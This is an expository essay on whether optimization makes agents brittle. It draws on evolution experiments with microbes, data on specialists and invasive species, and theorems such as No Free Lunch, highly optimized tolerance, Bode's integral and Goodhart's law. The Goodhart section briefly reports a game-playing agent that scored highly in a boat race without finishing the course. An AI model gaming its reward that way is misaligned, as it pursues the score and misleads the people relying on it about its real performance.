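Long experiments show the combined effect of many mutations, so it is hard to tell what any one of them did. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, therefore examined mutations one at a time. They bred *E. coli* under conditions that almost eliminated natural selection, so nearly any mutation that didn't kill the cell could persist. This gave them 80 strains, each one mutation away from its immediate ancestor. They compared each strain's growth with its ancestor's on 11 foods. The 11 foods form 55 pairs, so the 80 mutations gave 4,400 comparisons.

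In about 11% of these comparisons, the mutation helped on one food and harmed on the other. In about 35%, it helped on both or harmed on both, and in the rest it had no clear effect on at least one. Among beneficial mutations, which drive adaptation, the rate of opposite effects was about 4%. Earlier studies of about 20 beneficial mutations had put it at 10 to 14%. When a mutation had opposite effects, a large benefit often came with only a small harm.

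These percentages understate how often a mutation involves some trade-off, because each applies to only one pair of foods. Of the 80 mutations, 72 had opposite effects on the two foods in at least one pair, and the typical mutation did so in six of the 55 pairs. An organism that has adapted through dozens of mutations and then meets a wide variety of conditions is likely to do worse than its ancestor in some of them. For glucose and several other foods, mutations with larger effects were more likely to involve a trade-off, which suggests that rapid adaptation may do more harm elsewhere than slow adaptation. Sane and colleagues also treated any change in growth of less than 5% as no change, and they studied only the use of different foods. Trade-offs between, say, growing fast and surviving heat could be more common.

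Trade-offs may also appear only after the easy improvements have run out. *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization* (2022) describes bacteria that evolved on galactose, on fructose or on a mixture of the two. Early on, some of those grown on galactose improved on it without getting worse on fructose, while others got worse on fructose as they improved. After that, bacteria improved further on galactose only if they became worse than their ancestor on fructose. On the mixture, specialists in each sugar evolved, but no generalist did. Bacteria that specialized in fructose, however, did not get worse on galactose, perhaps because their ancestor used it so poorly that they had little ability to lose.

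A poor starting point may also explain one of the more favourable results. *Experimental Evolution Expands the Breadth of Adaptation to an Environmental Gradient* (2022) reports that five strains of *E. coli* that evolved under stable conditions became better adapted across a range of concentrations of the eight ingredients in their medium. The strains were missing parts of their genomes, so they may have started with general weaknesses, and repairing those would help almost anywhere.

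### Yeast on new foods and under stress

How well yeast kept on one food grows on another depends on which foods are involved. In *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast*, Samani and Bell (2016) kept each population of wild yeast on one of 12 foods, then tested it on others. Specializing in one food had on average no effect on the use of foods that yeast breaks down through the same series of chemical reactions, but it consistently reduced growth on foods broken down through a different series. The populations that had improved most on their own food were not the ones that had declined most on others, so Samani and Bell attributed the reductions to the decay of abilities the yeast no longer used.

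Even with these reductions, a population could still grow much better on an unfamiliar food than its ancestor had. Samani and Bell compared each population's growth on a food with the average for all the evolved populations on that food, and this average was always higher than the ancestor's growth. Across all foods, average growth had risen 6.6-fold.

Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, used many more populations, so they could see rare outcomes as well as typical ones. They followed 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for about 500 generations. Some grew in ordinary medium, some under constant salt or copper stress, and some in conditions that alternated daily.

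Yeast of the same species, evolved for the same length of time in the same laboratory, became brittle with salt but usually not with copper. Yeast that adapted to high salt became worse than its ancestor in ordinary medium, and yeast that adapted to ordinary medium became worse in high salt. Yeast that adapted to high copper did about as well as before in ordinary medium, and yeast that adapted to ordinary medium often became better at tolerating copper, which it had never encountered. Most lineages that adapted to a moderate level of either stress did not get worse at either extreme.

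The lineages that evolved in alternating conditions provide evidence about whether generalists adapt less well to each environment than specialists do. Fasanello and colleagues plotted each lineage's gain in ordinary medium against its gain under high stress, and drew a straight line between the averages for the two kinds of specialist. A generalist that achieved half of each specialist's improvement would fall on this line.

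| Generalist lineages | Below the line | On the line | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 58 | 30 | 17 |
| Copper | 46 | 34 | 8 |

Slightly more than half of the generalists fell below the line with each chemical. A trade-off is unlikely to explain the copper result, because adapting to copper did no harm in ordinary medium. The generalists had probably adapted more slowly because they spent only half their time in each condition. If so, more time might have closed the gap.

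The line is a lenient standard, because a generalist on it can still lose to each specialist in that specialist's own environment. But some of the lineages above the line beat the specialists even in the specialists' own environments. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that changing conditions may help a population find combinations of traits that constant conditions would steer it away from. These lineages were a minority, but they show that a generalist in this system doesn't have to be second best.

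### Parasites that change hosts

The strongest evidence that specializing in one environment makes organisms do worse in others comes from parasites. In *serial passage*, researchers repeatedly transfer a parasite between hosts of a kind it did not originally infect. Ebert (1998), in *Experimental evolution of parasites*, concluded that the parasite generally becomes more harmful to its new host and stops causing disease in its former one. Vaccine developers have long relied on this effect. The live vaccines against measles, polio and yellow fever contain viruses that became much less dangerous to people after many generations in other animals or lab-grown cells.

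The weakened virus does much worse in people than its ancestor did. The same thing has happened in quite different viruses, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one species. A probable reason is that a parasite has to fit its host closely. A surface protein that attaches more tightly to a monkey's cells may attach less well to a human's. There is no comparable reason why a bacterium that absorbs glucose faster should become worse at absorbing another sugar.

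Vaccines probably make the effect look more reliable than it is, because developers kept the strains that weakened and discarded the others. They also cared about how much disease a virus caused, which is not quite the same as how well it could reproduce and spread. The loss is not always permanent, either. Where few people are vaccinated, the weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine has occasionally spread from person to person for long enough to become dangerous again.

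Cooper recounts an even more extreme loss from the 1960s, when Sol Spiegelman and colleagues bred a virus that infects bacteria. They selected it only for how fast it was copied and supplied the copying enzyme, so the virus no longer needed to infect anything. It lost that ability along with 83% of its genome, because a shorter genome takes less time to copy. Optimization for one narrow measure removed nearly everything that did not contribute to it. Cooper thinks such drastic streamlining may be quite unusual in nature, where an organism usually has to do more than one thing to survive.

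Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, compared specialists directly with generalists. They raised a single-celled mosquito parasite in four genetically distinct lines of one mosquito species. Some parasite populations spent 13 generations in a single line, while others lived in a mixture of all four or moved from one line to another each generation.

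The specialists infected 73.7% of mosquitoes from their own line but 53.5% from the other lines, a home drop of about 20 percentage points. Both groups of generalists infected about 63.5%, so the specialists' infection rate away from home was about 10 points lower than the generalists'. The specialists that infected the most mosquitoes in their own line also tended to infect the fewest in the others, as one would expect if the gain had caused the loss. Specialization affected only infection. Once inside a mosquito, parasites produced about the same number of spores whatever their history.

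The experiment could not show whether the specialists had become worse than their ancestor at infecting other lines, because the parasite does not survive long in storage and Legros and Koella had no ancestor to test. If the ancestor infected 50% of mosquitoes in every line, the specialists had improved everywhere, and if it infected 60%, they had become worse away from home. The experiment also lasted only thirteen generations. The generalists had spent less time in each line than the specialists had in theirs, and might have caught up eventually. Averaged across all four lines, the generalists infected 63.5% of mosquitoes and the specialists 58.5%, but that difference could be due to chance.

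### How common the costs are

In 2017, Sexton and colleagues reviewed experiments and field studies and concluded that trade-offs between breadth and performance "may not be common determinants of niche breadth evolution". They acknowledged that researchers may have measured the wrong traits. In one study of disease-causing bacteria, for example, the strains that tolerated the widest range of conditions also performed best, but they killed infected flies more slowly. The conclusion is about what usually determines niche breadth, so it is compatible with severe trade-offs in particular cases, such as a virus that has adapted to a new host.

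In another 2017 review, Bono and colleagues examined 40 evolution experiments to find out when trade-offs appear. According to Sexton and colleagues, the review found that trade-offs were more likely when a population evolved in a uniform environment, where selection cannot act against harm that appears only in other environments. Fasanello and colleagues add that it found trade-offs less often in shorter experiments. These findings suggest that highly optimized agents are most likely to have trade-offs after long training in a single unvarying environment, and that finding none after a few hundred generations is weak evidence that none will appear later. Visher and Boots concluded in 2020 that mutation accumulation had driven specialization in Lenski's bacteria, but they cite another experiment suggesting that its importance relative to antagonistic pleiotropy may depend on the environment.

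## How do species fare when their surroundings change or they are moved?

Researchers who breed microbes choose the new environment and usually change one thing about it. In the wild, much changes at once, as when farmers clear a forest or a ship carries a crab to another ocean. Ecologists mostly compare specialists with generalists that face the same change, which tests for a loss to a rival. They can't test for net loss, because they have no frozen ancestors to revive for comparison. They usually measure whether a species declines, spreads or dies out.

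### Extinction among specialists

*Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* (Colles, Liow and Prinzing, 2009) compares the findings of ecologists, who follow living species over decades; palaeontologists, who measure how long groups lasted in the fossil record; and biologists who reconstruct family trees from living species. The three fields had reached partly different answers to the title's question.

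Ecologists have usually found that specialists fare worse than generalists. Among birds, bats, bumblebees and plants, species tied to a few habitats were more likely to decline. In Britain, mobile butterflies that use many habitats spread north while specialists declined. The effect of diet was less consistent. Bats and bumblebees with narrow diets declined no more than others, but among plants and the insects that eat or pollinate them, specialists were at higher risk of disappearing locally in 13 of 15 cases.

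Poor sampling may exaggerate this pattern. If observers see a rare bird only twice, they can record it in at most two habitats, so it looks like a specialist even if it could live in ten. Specialists also tend to occupy smaller areas, and a species with a small range is vulnerable whatever its abilities, because one harmful change can affect the whole range. Butterflies with limited ranges were three times as likely to die out as widespread ones. In one fossil study, specialization no longer predicted how long a group survived once the analysis accounted for the size of its range.

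The fossil record as a whole gives weaker support. Specialists lasted less time than generalists in 10 of 16 studies and survived mass extinctions less well in four of six. Sea urchins with mixed diets survived the extinction that killed the dinosaurs better than plant-eating ones, and extinct members of the dog family that ate almost nothing but meat lasted less time than their less specialized relatives. But species restricted to particular environments lasted less time in only four of eight studies.

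About 80% of the family-tree studies of specialization found evidence against it being an *evolutionary dead end*. If it were one, specialists would lose the capacity to adapt to anything else. They would rarely have generalist descendants, and most specialist lineages would be recent because the older ones had died out. Bark beetles that feed on a single genus of tree do fit this description. But seed beetles that specialized in acacias gave rise to generalists and to specialists on other plants. An African plant that relied on resin-collecting pollinators reached Madagascar, where there were none, and came to depend on a wider range of insects.

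These reconstructions are also weak evidence in one respect, because they infer what ancestors were like from their living descendants. Every study that sampled more specialists than generalists rejected the idea that specialization is a dead end, compared with about two-thirds of the other studies. When Colles and colleagues looked only at the few studies without the biases they had identified, specialists did worse than generalists in 73% of the ecological studies, 45% of the fossil studies and 43% of the family-tree studies.

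Part of the remaining gap may come from counting species in some cases and lineages in others. When a specialist's numbers fall, its scattered populations can become isolated and evolve into separate species. A lineage of specialists may therefore persist despite losing species often, because it also produces them often. The lineage is then not brittle, even though each of its species is, in the sense of doing worse than a generalist would.

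Specialists also differ in why they are specialized. An insect whose mouthparts fit only one plant has no alternative when that plant disappears. Another insect may be able to eat several plants but eat only the best one because it has enough time to search for it, so it looks just as specialized until it has to switch. A third may need a particular chemical that several plants contain, so it can replace a lost plant with another that contains the chemical. An organism's behavior at home is therefore an unreliable guide to what it could do elsewhere.

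### Common in one place or spread over many

The proverb about the jack of all trades also implies that specialists do better than generalists at home, which a higher risk of extinction does not show. *Jack-of-all-trades paradigm meets long-term data* (Sudta, Salcido and colleagues, 2022) examined this with 18 years of records from Ecuador, covering 1,917 kinds of caterpillar told apart by appearance. Caterpillars with narrower diets lived in fewer places than generalists but were more abundant where they occurred.

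A cost of generalism would produce this pattern, but so might large differences in plants from place to place, because a caterpillar with a broad diet would then turn up in more places. The pattern also fits a neutral explanation, in which no species is better than another at using a plant. Some specialists were rare, too. Since nobody moved the caterpillars, the records cannot show how a specialist would do on a plant it had never encountered.

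### Species carried to new places

People have moved thousands of species outside their native ranges, in effect running a huge, poorly recorded transplant experiment. Biologists divide an invasion into steps. People transport a species, it escapes or is released, it *establishes* a self-sustaining population, and it spreads. The *tens rule*, which became popular in the 1990s, predicts that about 10% of species complete each step. Of 1,000 released species, 100 would establish and 10 of those would spread.

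Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek note in their chapter of *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, 2018) that the figure came from a hunch that most species fail. They combined 102 tests of the rule and found much higher rates. On average, more than 40% of introduced species established, and more than 30% of established species spread. The table gives averages by group. "Harm" means significant damage to nature, the economy or human health.

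| Group | Species completing each step | Established species that do harm | Introduced species that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 23% | Over 30% | 15% |
| Vertebrates | 51% | Over 30% | Too few studies |

Across all groups, about 16% of introduced species did harm, compared with the 1% that the tens rule implies, though few studies have measured this. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds established, and that 63% of the established mammals and 34% of the established birds became invasive. Roughly half of the introduced mammals and a sixth of the introduced birds therefore became invasive.

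Whether an introduced species becomes invasive depends on the destination as well as the species. Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley analysed more than 12,000 plants and found that 17% to 25% of established foreign species become invasive, according to *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, the US research centre they work with. The rate was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some mainlands.

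All these rates depend on counting failed introductions, which often leave no record. Botanists are more likely to notice a kudzu vine that smothers a hillside than a seedling that dies by the roadside. Even for birds and mammals, whose failures are the best recorded, the records are incomplete. Those for introduced birds in Britain and Hawaii omit many failed releases, so the success rates calculated from them are too high. Coppis and Gittenberger (2024), in *Seventies Rule for the Establishment of Non-Native Marine Species*, propose a much higher establishment rate for marine species newly detected in an area, but a species that dies out within weeks may never be detected.

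An estimate of how often introductions succeed also has to distinguish species from attempts. If each release has a 10% chance of success, a species released ten times has about a 65% chance of establishing somewhere (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A list of species would record one success and omit the failures. People released 35 pairs of starlings around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892, but the birds apparently died out, since the first confirmed record of the species in the state dates from 1943. Starlings now live throughout the United States, according to *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (2025) reports that 744 of the 1,466 bird introductions in a worldwide dataset failed.

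Introduced species often fail to establish, and only about a quarter of those that do establish cause significant harm. Liu and Essl (2024), in *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, describe most established newcomers as inconspicuous. But even a low rate produces many harmful species when people introduce enough of them. At the 6% rate for plants, a country that receives 1,000 foreign plant species can expect about 60 harmful ones. A single introduction can also spread widely. Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and within three decades their descendants had spread across Europe. *Introduction, spread, and impacts of invasive alien mammal species in Europe* lists established populations of muskrats in 32 countries and of American mink in 28.

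### Why some species succeed away from home

The number of individuals that arrive is one of the most consistent influences on whether a species establishes itself (reviewed in Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018, *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*). Even in a suitable place, a small group may die out after one cold week or because its members cannot find mates. Many failed introductions are therefore poor evidence that the species was brittle, since the same species might have thrived if people had released a hundred birds instead of six.

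A similar climate also helps an introduced species establish itself, as does a large destination. Jeschke and Pyšek note that a species is more likely to find suitable conditions somewhere in the United States than in Liechtenstein. An invader that settles in a climate like its own is still in an environment close to its home one in the respects that matter to it, even if it has crossed an ocean, so its success is weak evidence that it could cope with a large distribution shift.

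The effect of niche breadth is harder to assess. Many successful invaders can broaden their niches and tolerate variable conditions, as Richardson (2025) notes in *Increasing Global Expansion Speeds of Marine Invaders*, but this does not show how many unsuccessful species were equally tolerant. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* covers both successes and failures among birds brought to Taiwan. Species that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59.0% chance of establishing, compared with 23.2% for the others. A wide geographic range was the next most important predictor. Both findings fit the idea that generalists establish more easily in new places, but they could also mean that people move widespread birds more often and in larger numbers.

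Some species do better away than at home. According to the *enemy release hypothesis*, this is because they are free of the predators, parasites and diseases that kept them in check. A related idea is that newcomers have weapons that local species have never encountered, such as the cane toad's poison. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 106 tests of enemy release, of which 54% supported it. Later tests supported it slightly less often than early ones, perhaps because researchers tend to start with the organisms in which an effect is strongest.

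Thriving abroad looks less typical in a broader sample. A project led by Jennifer Firn compared plants at 65 sites worldwide and found that introduced plants were, on average, no more abundant in their new ranges than in their native ones (Iowa State University, 2011). Introduced ranges also tend to be smaller than native ones. *Global terrestrial invasions* (2023) gives median introduced and native ranges of 441,000 and 2.0 million square kilometres for plants, and 112,000 and 1.8 million for birds. However, many of these species are still spreading, and plants that arrived earlier tend to occupy more of the area suitable for them.

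If a species does better in a new environment than at home, this may only mean that the new environment is easier. Even an organism that has lost some of its abilities can flourish if it doesn't need them there.

### Domesticated organisms without human care

Domestication resembles the training of an AI model more closely than natural selection does, because people choose which traits to favour. Some domesticated animals and plants, such as the Pekingese dog and maize, cannot survive without people. Maize holds its kernels so firmly on the cob that someone has to remove and sow them.

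Many domesticated lineages have formed *feral* populations, meaning free-living ones descended mainly from domesticated ancestors. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) lists examples including dogs, cats, rabbits, pigs, horses, donkeys, goats, sheep, cattle, camels, chickens, turkeys, pigeons and honeybees, and among crops rice, rye, sorghum, radish and sugar beet. Thousands of years of breeding for human purposes therefore need not leave a lineage helpless. The list gives no success rate, because nobody knows how many escaped animals and spilled seeds died without descendants. Many feral organisms also live on farmland or in cities rather than in wild places, and people still feed some feral cats and horses.

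Species often need to evolve further to succeed in new surroundings. Farmers selected rice that keeps its grains until harvest, which is a handicap for a plant that has to scatter its own seeds. Feral rice in the United States regained the ability to scatter them through changes elsewhere in its genome, while the main gene that farmers selected remains in its domesticated form. In Southeast Asia, feral rice regained the ability at least partly by interbreeding with wild rice. The plants that first escaped may have been poor at living wild, even though their descendants became good at it.

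Crops that become weeds or invaders have often interbred. Of 23 such crops, about half descended from a single domesticated lineage and half from a mixture of either several crops or a crop and a wild relative. California's wild radish is a cross between the cultivated radish and a wild one. It produced more offspring than either parent when researchers grew all three in places it had invaded, and it has displaced both. Interbreeding can also do harm. Crosses between farmed and wild fish often do worse in the wild than purely wild fish, and wolves, wild boar and partridges that have interbred with domesticated or captive-bred relatives often get only about 5–10% of their genes from them.

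Many domesticated animals have smaller brains than their wild ancestors, and most feral populations that researchers have measured have not regained the lost size. The dingo, which has lived wild in Australia for at least 3,000 years, is an exception, with a larger brain than domestic dogs of similar size. Behaviour seems to recover more readily. For example, feral roosters are warier of predators than farmyard ones. Researchers have often compared feral animals with domestic breeds other than the ones they came from, so it is unclear how much of each difference arose after the animals escaped. But feral pigs and cats have established themselves on several continents without their ancestors' larger brains, so a lineage can lose something through optimization for life with people and still be able to live without them.

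## Is there a mathematical reason why optimization must cause brittleness?

Biologists have found that some specialists lost nearly all their performance away from home while others lost none, so their experiments cannot show that optimization *must* cause brittleness. A mathematical proof could show this, at least for agents that satisfy its assumptions. Several theorems from computer science, physics and engineering seem to do so. Most of them hold something fixed, such as a total score or a budget, so a gain in one place forces a loss in another. How much they imply about real agents depends on whether those agents face a similar constraint.

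### Counting every possible world equally

The best-known candidates are the *No Free Lunch theorems*. The computer scientist David Wolpert published the first in 1996, about programs that learn from labelled examples, such as spam filters. If each label is yes or no, every such program is right about exactly half of the examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published another about procedures that search for the best solution to a problem. It implies that any two such procedures do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

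Four emails are enough to show why. Each is either spam or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. A learner finds out that the first three are spam and has to guess the fourth. Only two worlds fit what it has seen, one in which the fourth email is spam and one in which it isn't. If all 16 worlds were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, and any guess has a 50% chance of being right. The same holds whatever the first three labels were. Following the majority, going against it and tossing a coin all work half the time, because for every world in which a guess is right, there is another that differs only in the fourth label, where the same guess is wrong.

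The theorem seems to make brittleness unavoidable if all worlds have equal weight. An agent that optimization raises above 50% in some worlds must then fall below 50% in others, so it gets worse there if it began at 50% everywhere. Even then, a generalist has the same average as a specialist, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the optimized agent to lose to a rival. The result also depends on the equal weights. Suppose instead that the two worlds in which all four emails have the same label are each three times as common as any other world. After three spam emails, the fourth then has a 3/4 probability of being spam, and following the majority beats doing the opposite.

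Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the real world favours some patterns over others in much the same way. They measure how patterned data are by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Among strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program that is 10 or more digits shorter than the string. If all possible worlds count equally, then almost all of what is counted is noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal.

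Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and used them to train networks built for photographs. The networks predicted well, although the tables had no visual structure. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained networks with random parameters showed a similar preference for simplicity.

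This reply defeats the argument from No Free Lunch, but it doesn't show that trained agents can cope with a distribution shift. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a problem that a learner handles badly from unusual or malicious test cases on which a trained model fails. A preference for simple patterns helps in a new environment only if the simplest pattern in the home environment still holds there. Goldblum and colleagues also cite work in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned shortcuts for problems with a nested structure and then generalized poorly.

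Another version of the theorem holds regardless of how common each world is. For every learner, there is some task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly. Every agent is therefore brittle *somewhere*, but the theorem doesn't show whether the agent will ever encounter that task.

### Protection against the wrong hazard

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle made a more direct argument for brittleness with their theory of *highly optimized tolerance*, developed from 1999 onward. It holds that systems tuned to withstand expected disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a simplified forest on a grid, where each square has a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square and burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterward.

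If someone plants trees at random, denser planting raises the yield until most of the trees connect, after which one spark can destroy much of the forest. Planting each tree where it most increases the expected yield instead produces compact patches separated by firebreaks. The firebreaks are close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, this method achieved yields above 90%.

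The optimized forest depends on details that hardly matter in a random one. For example, a single misplaced tree can carry fire across a firebreak. If sparks start landing everywhere equally often, large fires become more common than small ones, because the biggest patches of trees are where fires weren't expected. *Complexity and robustness* (2002), a later paper on the theory, makes the strongest version of the claim, that intricate structure and a mixture of robustness and fragility are "inevitably intertwined".

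Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe a general form of the problem, in which a designer divides a fixed amount of some protective resource among possible events to minimize the average loss. In a simple invented example, a village has one unit of protection to divide between floods and fires. The next disaster has a 90% chance of being a flood and a 10% chance of being a fire, and the damage is 1 divided by the protection against that disaster.

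If floods get a share *r* of the protection and fires get the rest, the expected loss is 0.9/*r* + 0.1/(1 − *r*). At the best split, moving a little protection either way makes no difference to the expected loss, so the shares must be proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. Since √0.9 is three times √0.1, floods get 0.75 and fires get 0.25. The expected loss is then 1.6, compared with 2.0 for an even split. Suppose the climate then changes and the two probabilities swap.

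| Village | Flood protection | Fire protection | Loss before the swap | Loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Optimized | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.73 |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.64 | 2.92 |
| Optimized, double budget | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.87 |
| Even split, double budget | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one unit of protection, the optimized village is brittle in all three senses. Its loss more than doubles, and it ends up worse off than a village that split its protection evenly, whether that is a rival or the same village before it optimized. It only falls behind after a large change, since it still does better than the even village as long as floods make up more than 75% of disasters. If a third kind of disaster arrives that neither village prepared for, both are equally helpless, so the optimized village is no more fragile to the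 completely unexpected than the even one.

Doubling the optimized village's budget halves all its losses. After the swap it loses 1.87, which is less than the even village loses with the old budget. The trade-off is unavoidable only while the budget is fixed, and a larger budget can outweigh it. A large specialist may therefore outperform a small generalist even in the generalist's best conditions. After the swap, though, the large specialist still does worse than it did at home and worse than an equally large generalist.

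A designer can also gain some safety by giving up a little average performance. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) designed forests by weighting large losses more heavily than small ones. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 or 0.888, depending on how strongly the design avoided risk, and total losses no longer occurred. They conjectured that such forests would also cope better if the sparks moved, but did not test this. The conjecture holds for the village. The cautious version in the table minimizes the average *square* of the loss, which raises the expected loss by 2.5% before the swap and reduces it by 22% afterward.

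How someone measures success can matter more than how hard they optimize for it. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated up to 1,000 small forests that reproduced with random changes and competed for space. They scored one type, the hares, by what survived a single spark in each generation, and another, the tortoises, by the average over all possible sparks. The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks were rare, grew denser and crowded out the tortoises. Eventually a spark landed in that corner and killed nearly all the hares. The hares recovered only because the simulation always preserved the 50 best forests of each type.

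Both types were highly optimized, and the probabilities of the sparks never changed. The hares were brittle because a rare danger affected their score only after it had struck. The tortoises' score always included that danger, and they survived, but they usually lost to less careful competitors.

Fragility also need not mean a net loss. Carlson and Doyle mention that water flowing through a straight, polished pipe can stay smooth at more than a hundred times the speed at which it becomes turbulent in a rough, twisting pipe. Slight roughness or vibration can destroy this advantage, which gives the polished pipe a huge home drop but presumably leaves it no worse than the rough one.

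### A conservation law for feedback

Control engineers have an exact trade-off of this kind. A feedback controller, such as an aircraft's autopilot, measures an error and acts to reduce it. Its *sensitivity*, written |S(ω)|, is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. A value of 0.5 halves the disturbance, while a value of 2 doubles it. The American engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, under certain conditions,

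∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing the curve down at some frequencies makes it rise at others. If an autopilot halves disturbances across a band of frequencies 10 units wide, it could double them across another band of the same width, or amplify them by only about 7% across a band 100 units wide. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, note that spreading the amplification very widely requires a controller that responds to an excessive range of frequencies, which is rarely practical.

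For the result to hold, the system must be linear, so that twice the disturbance produces twice the response, and its behaviour must not change over time. It must be stable both with and without the controller. Its response must also fall off quickly enough at high frequencies, which formally means that the expression for the loop has at least two more poles (values at which it becomes infinite) than zeros (values at which it equals zero).

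The trade-off gets worse if the system is unstable without control, because the integral then equals π times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles. With a single unstable pole at 1, the autopilot that confines the amplification to a band 10 units wide would have to amplify disturbances there by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 2. The trade-off can become easier when the response falls off more slowly. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example with only one more pole than zeros, in which the integral is −π/2 and the controller reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them.

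Bode's integral proves that, in linear systems that respond to inputs the same way over time, improving performance in one frequency range worsens it in another. The theorem does not cover neural networks, which are not linear, or agents that recognize new conditions and change their strategy, since their responses change over time.

### When the score stops tracking the goal

Optimization can also fail because it targets the wrong thing. *Goodhart's law* is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about training that rewards the wrong thing, gives the example of an agent that learned to play a boat-racing video game and scored highly without finishing the course.

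A hypothetical example shows how stricter selection can help at first and then stop helping. A developer has a million candidate models whose true ability follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test measures ability perfectly, except that a flaw gives one model in a thousand an enormous bonus regardless of its ability. The top 10% of scorers have an average ability of 1.74, and the top 1% average 2.43. But the top 0.1% are all models that received the bonus, and their average ability is 0, the same as if the developer had picked models at random.

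The outcome of optimization depends on how often very large errors occur. If ability and error follow the same bell curve, each extra point on the test still brings half a point of ability on average, however strict the selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak effect for errors that follow a bell curve. Errors are more dangerous when they have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. If their tail is a power law thicker than the goal's, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a "weak" regime, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a "strong" one, in which it does harm.

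Goodhart's law applies to brittleness if the test score is an agent's performance at home and the goal is its performance elsewhere. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimizing for home keeps improving performance elsewhere, but more slowly than at home, so the gap between the two grows even though performance elsewhere never falls. In the weak regime, the agent may end up no better elsewhere than it began, and a less optimized rival may beat it there. Only in the strong regime could the agent end up worse elsewhere than it began.

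Many of these results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that a relationship between the goal and the error doesn't change the nature of the effect when neither has a heavy tail. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimization does harm.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimizing an imperfect reward first improves and then worsens the true outcome "with high probability" across a wide range of environments and rewards. The decline is therefore common but not inevitable. Developers seldom know in advance how the reward's errors are distributed, so they can't easily tell when the decline will begin.

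### What an agent must know to cope with change

Other theorems instead assume that an agent already does well across many goals or conditions, and prove that it must have learned a *world model*. Here, that means a set of probabilities for what will happen next, given the current situation and the agent's action. People also use the term for other things, including video generators and simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

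Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue goals made of several steps. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out each transition probability *P* in its environment with an error of at most

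√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose an action opens a door with an unknown probability. One goal is for the door to open at most *k* times in 100 attempts, and the other is for it to open more than *k* times. A competent agent pursues the goal that is more likely to be achieved. If it switches from one goal to the other when *k* is around 30, its behaviour reveals that the door opens about 30% of the time.

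For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without an accurate model of rare events. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action may not need a world model.

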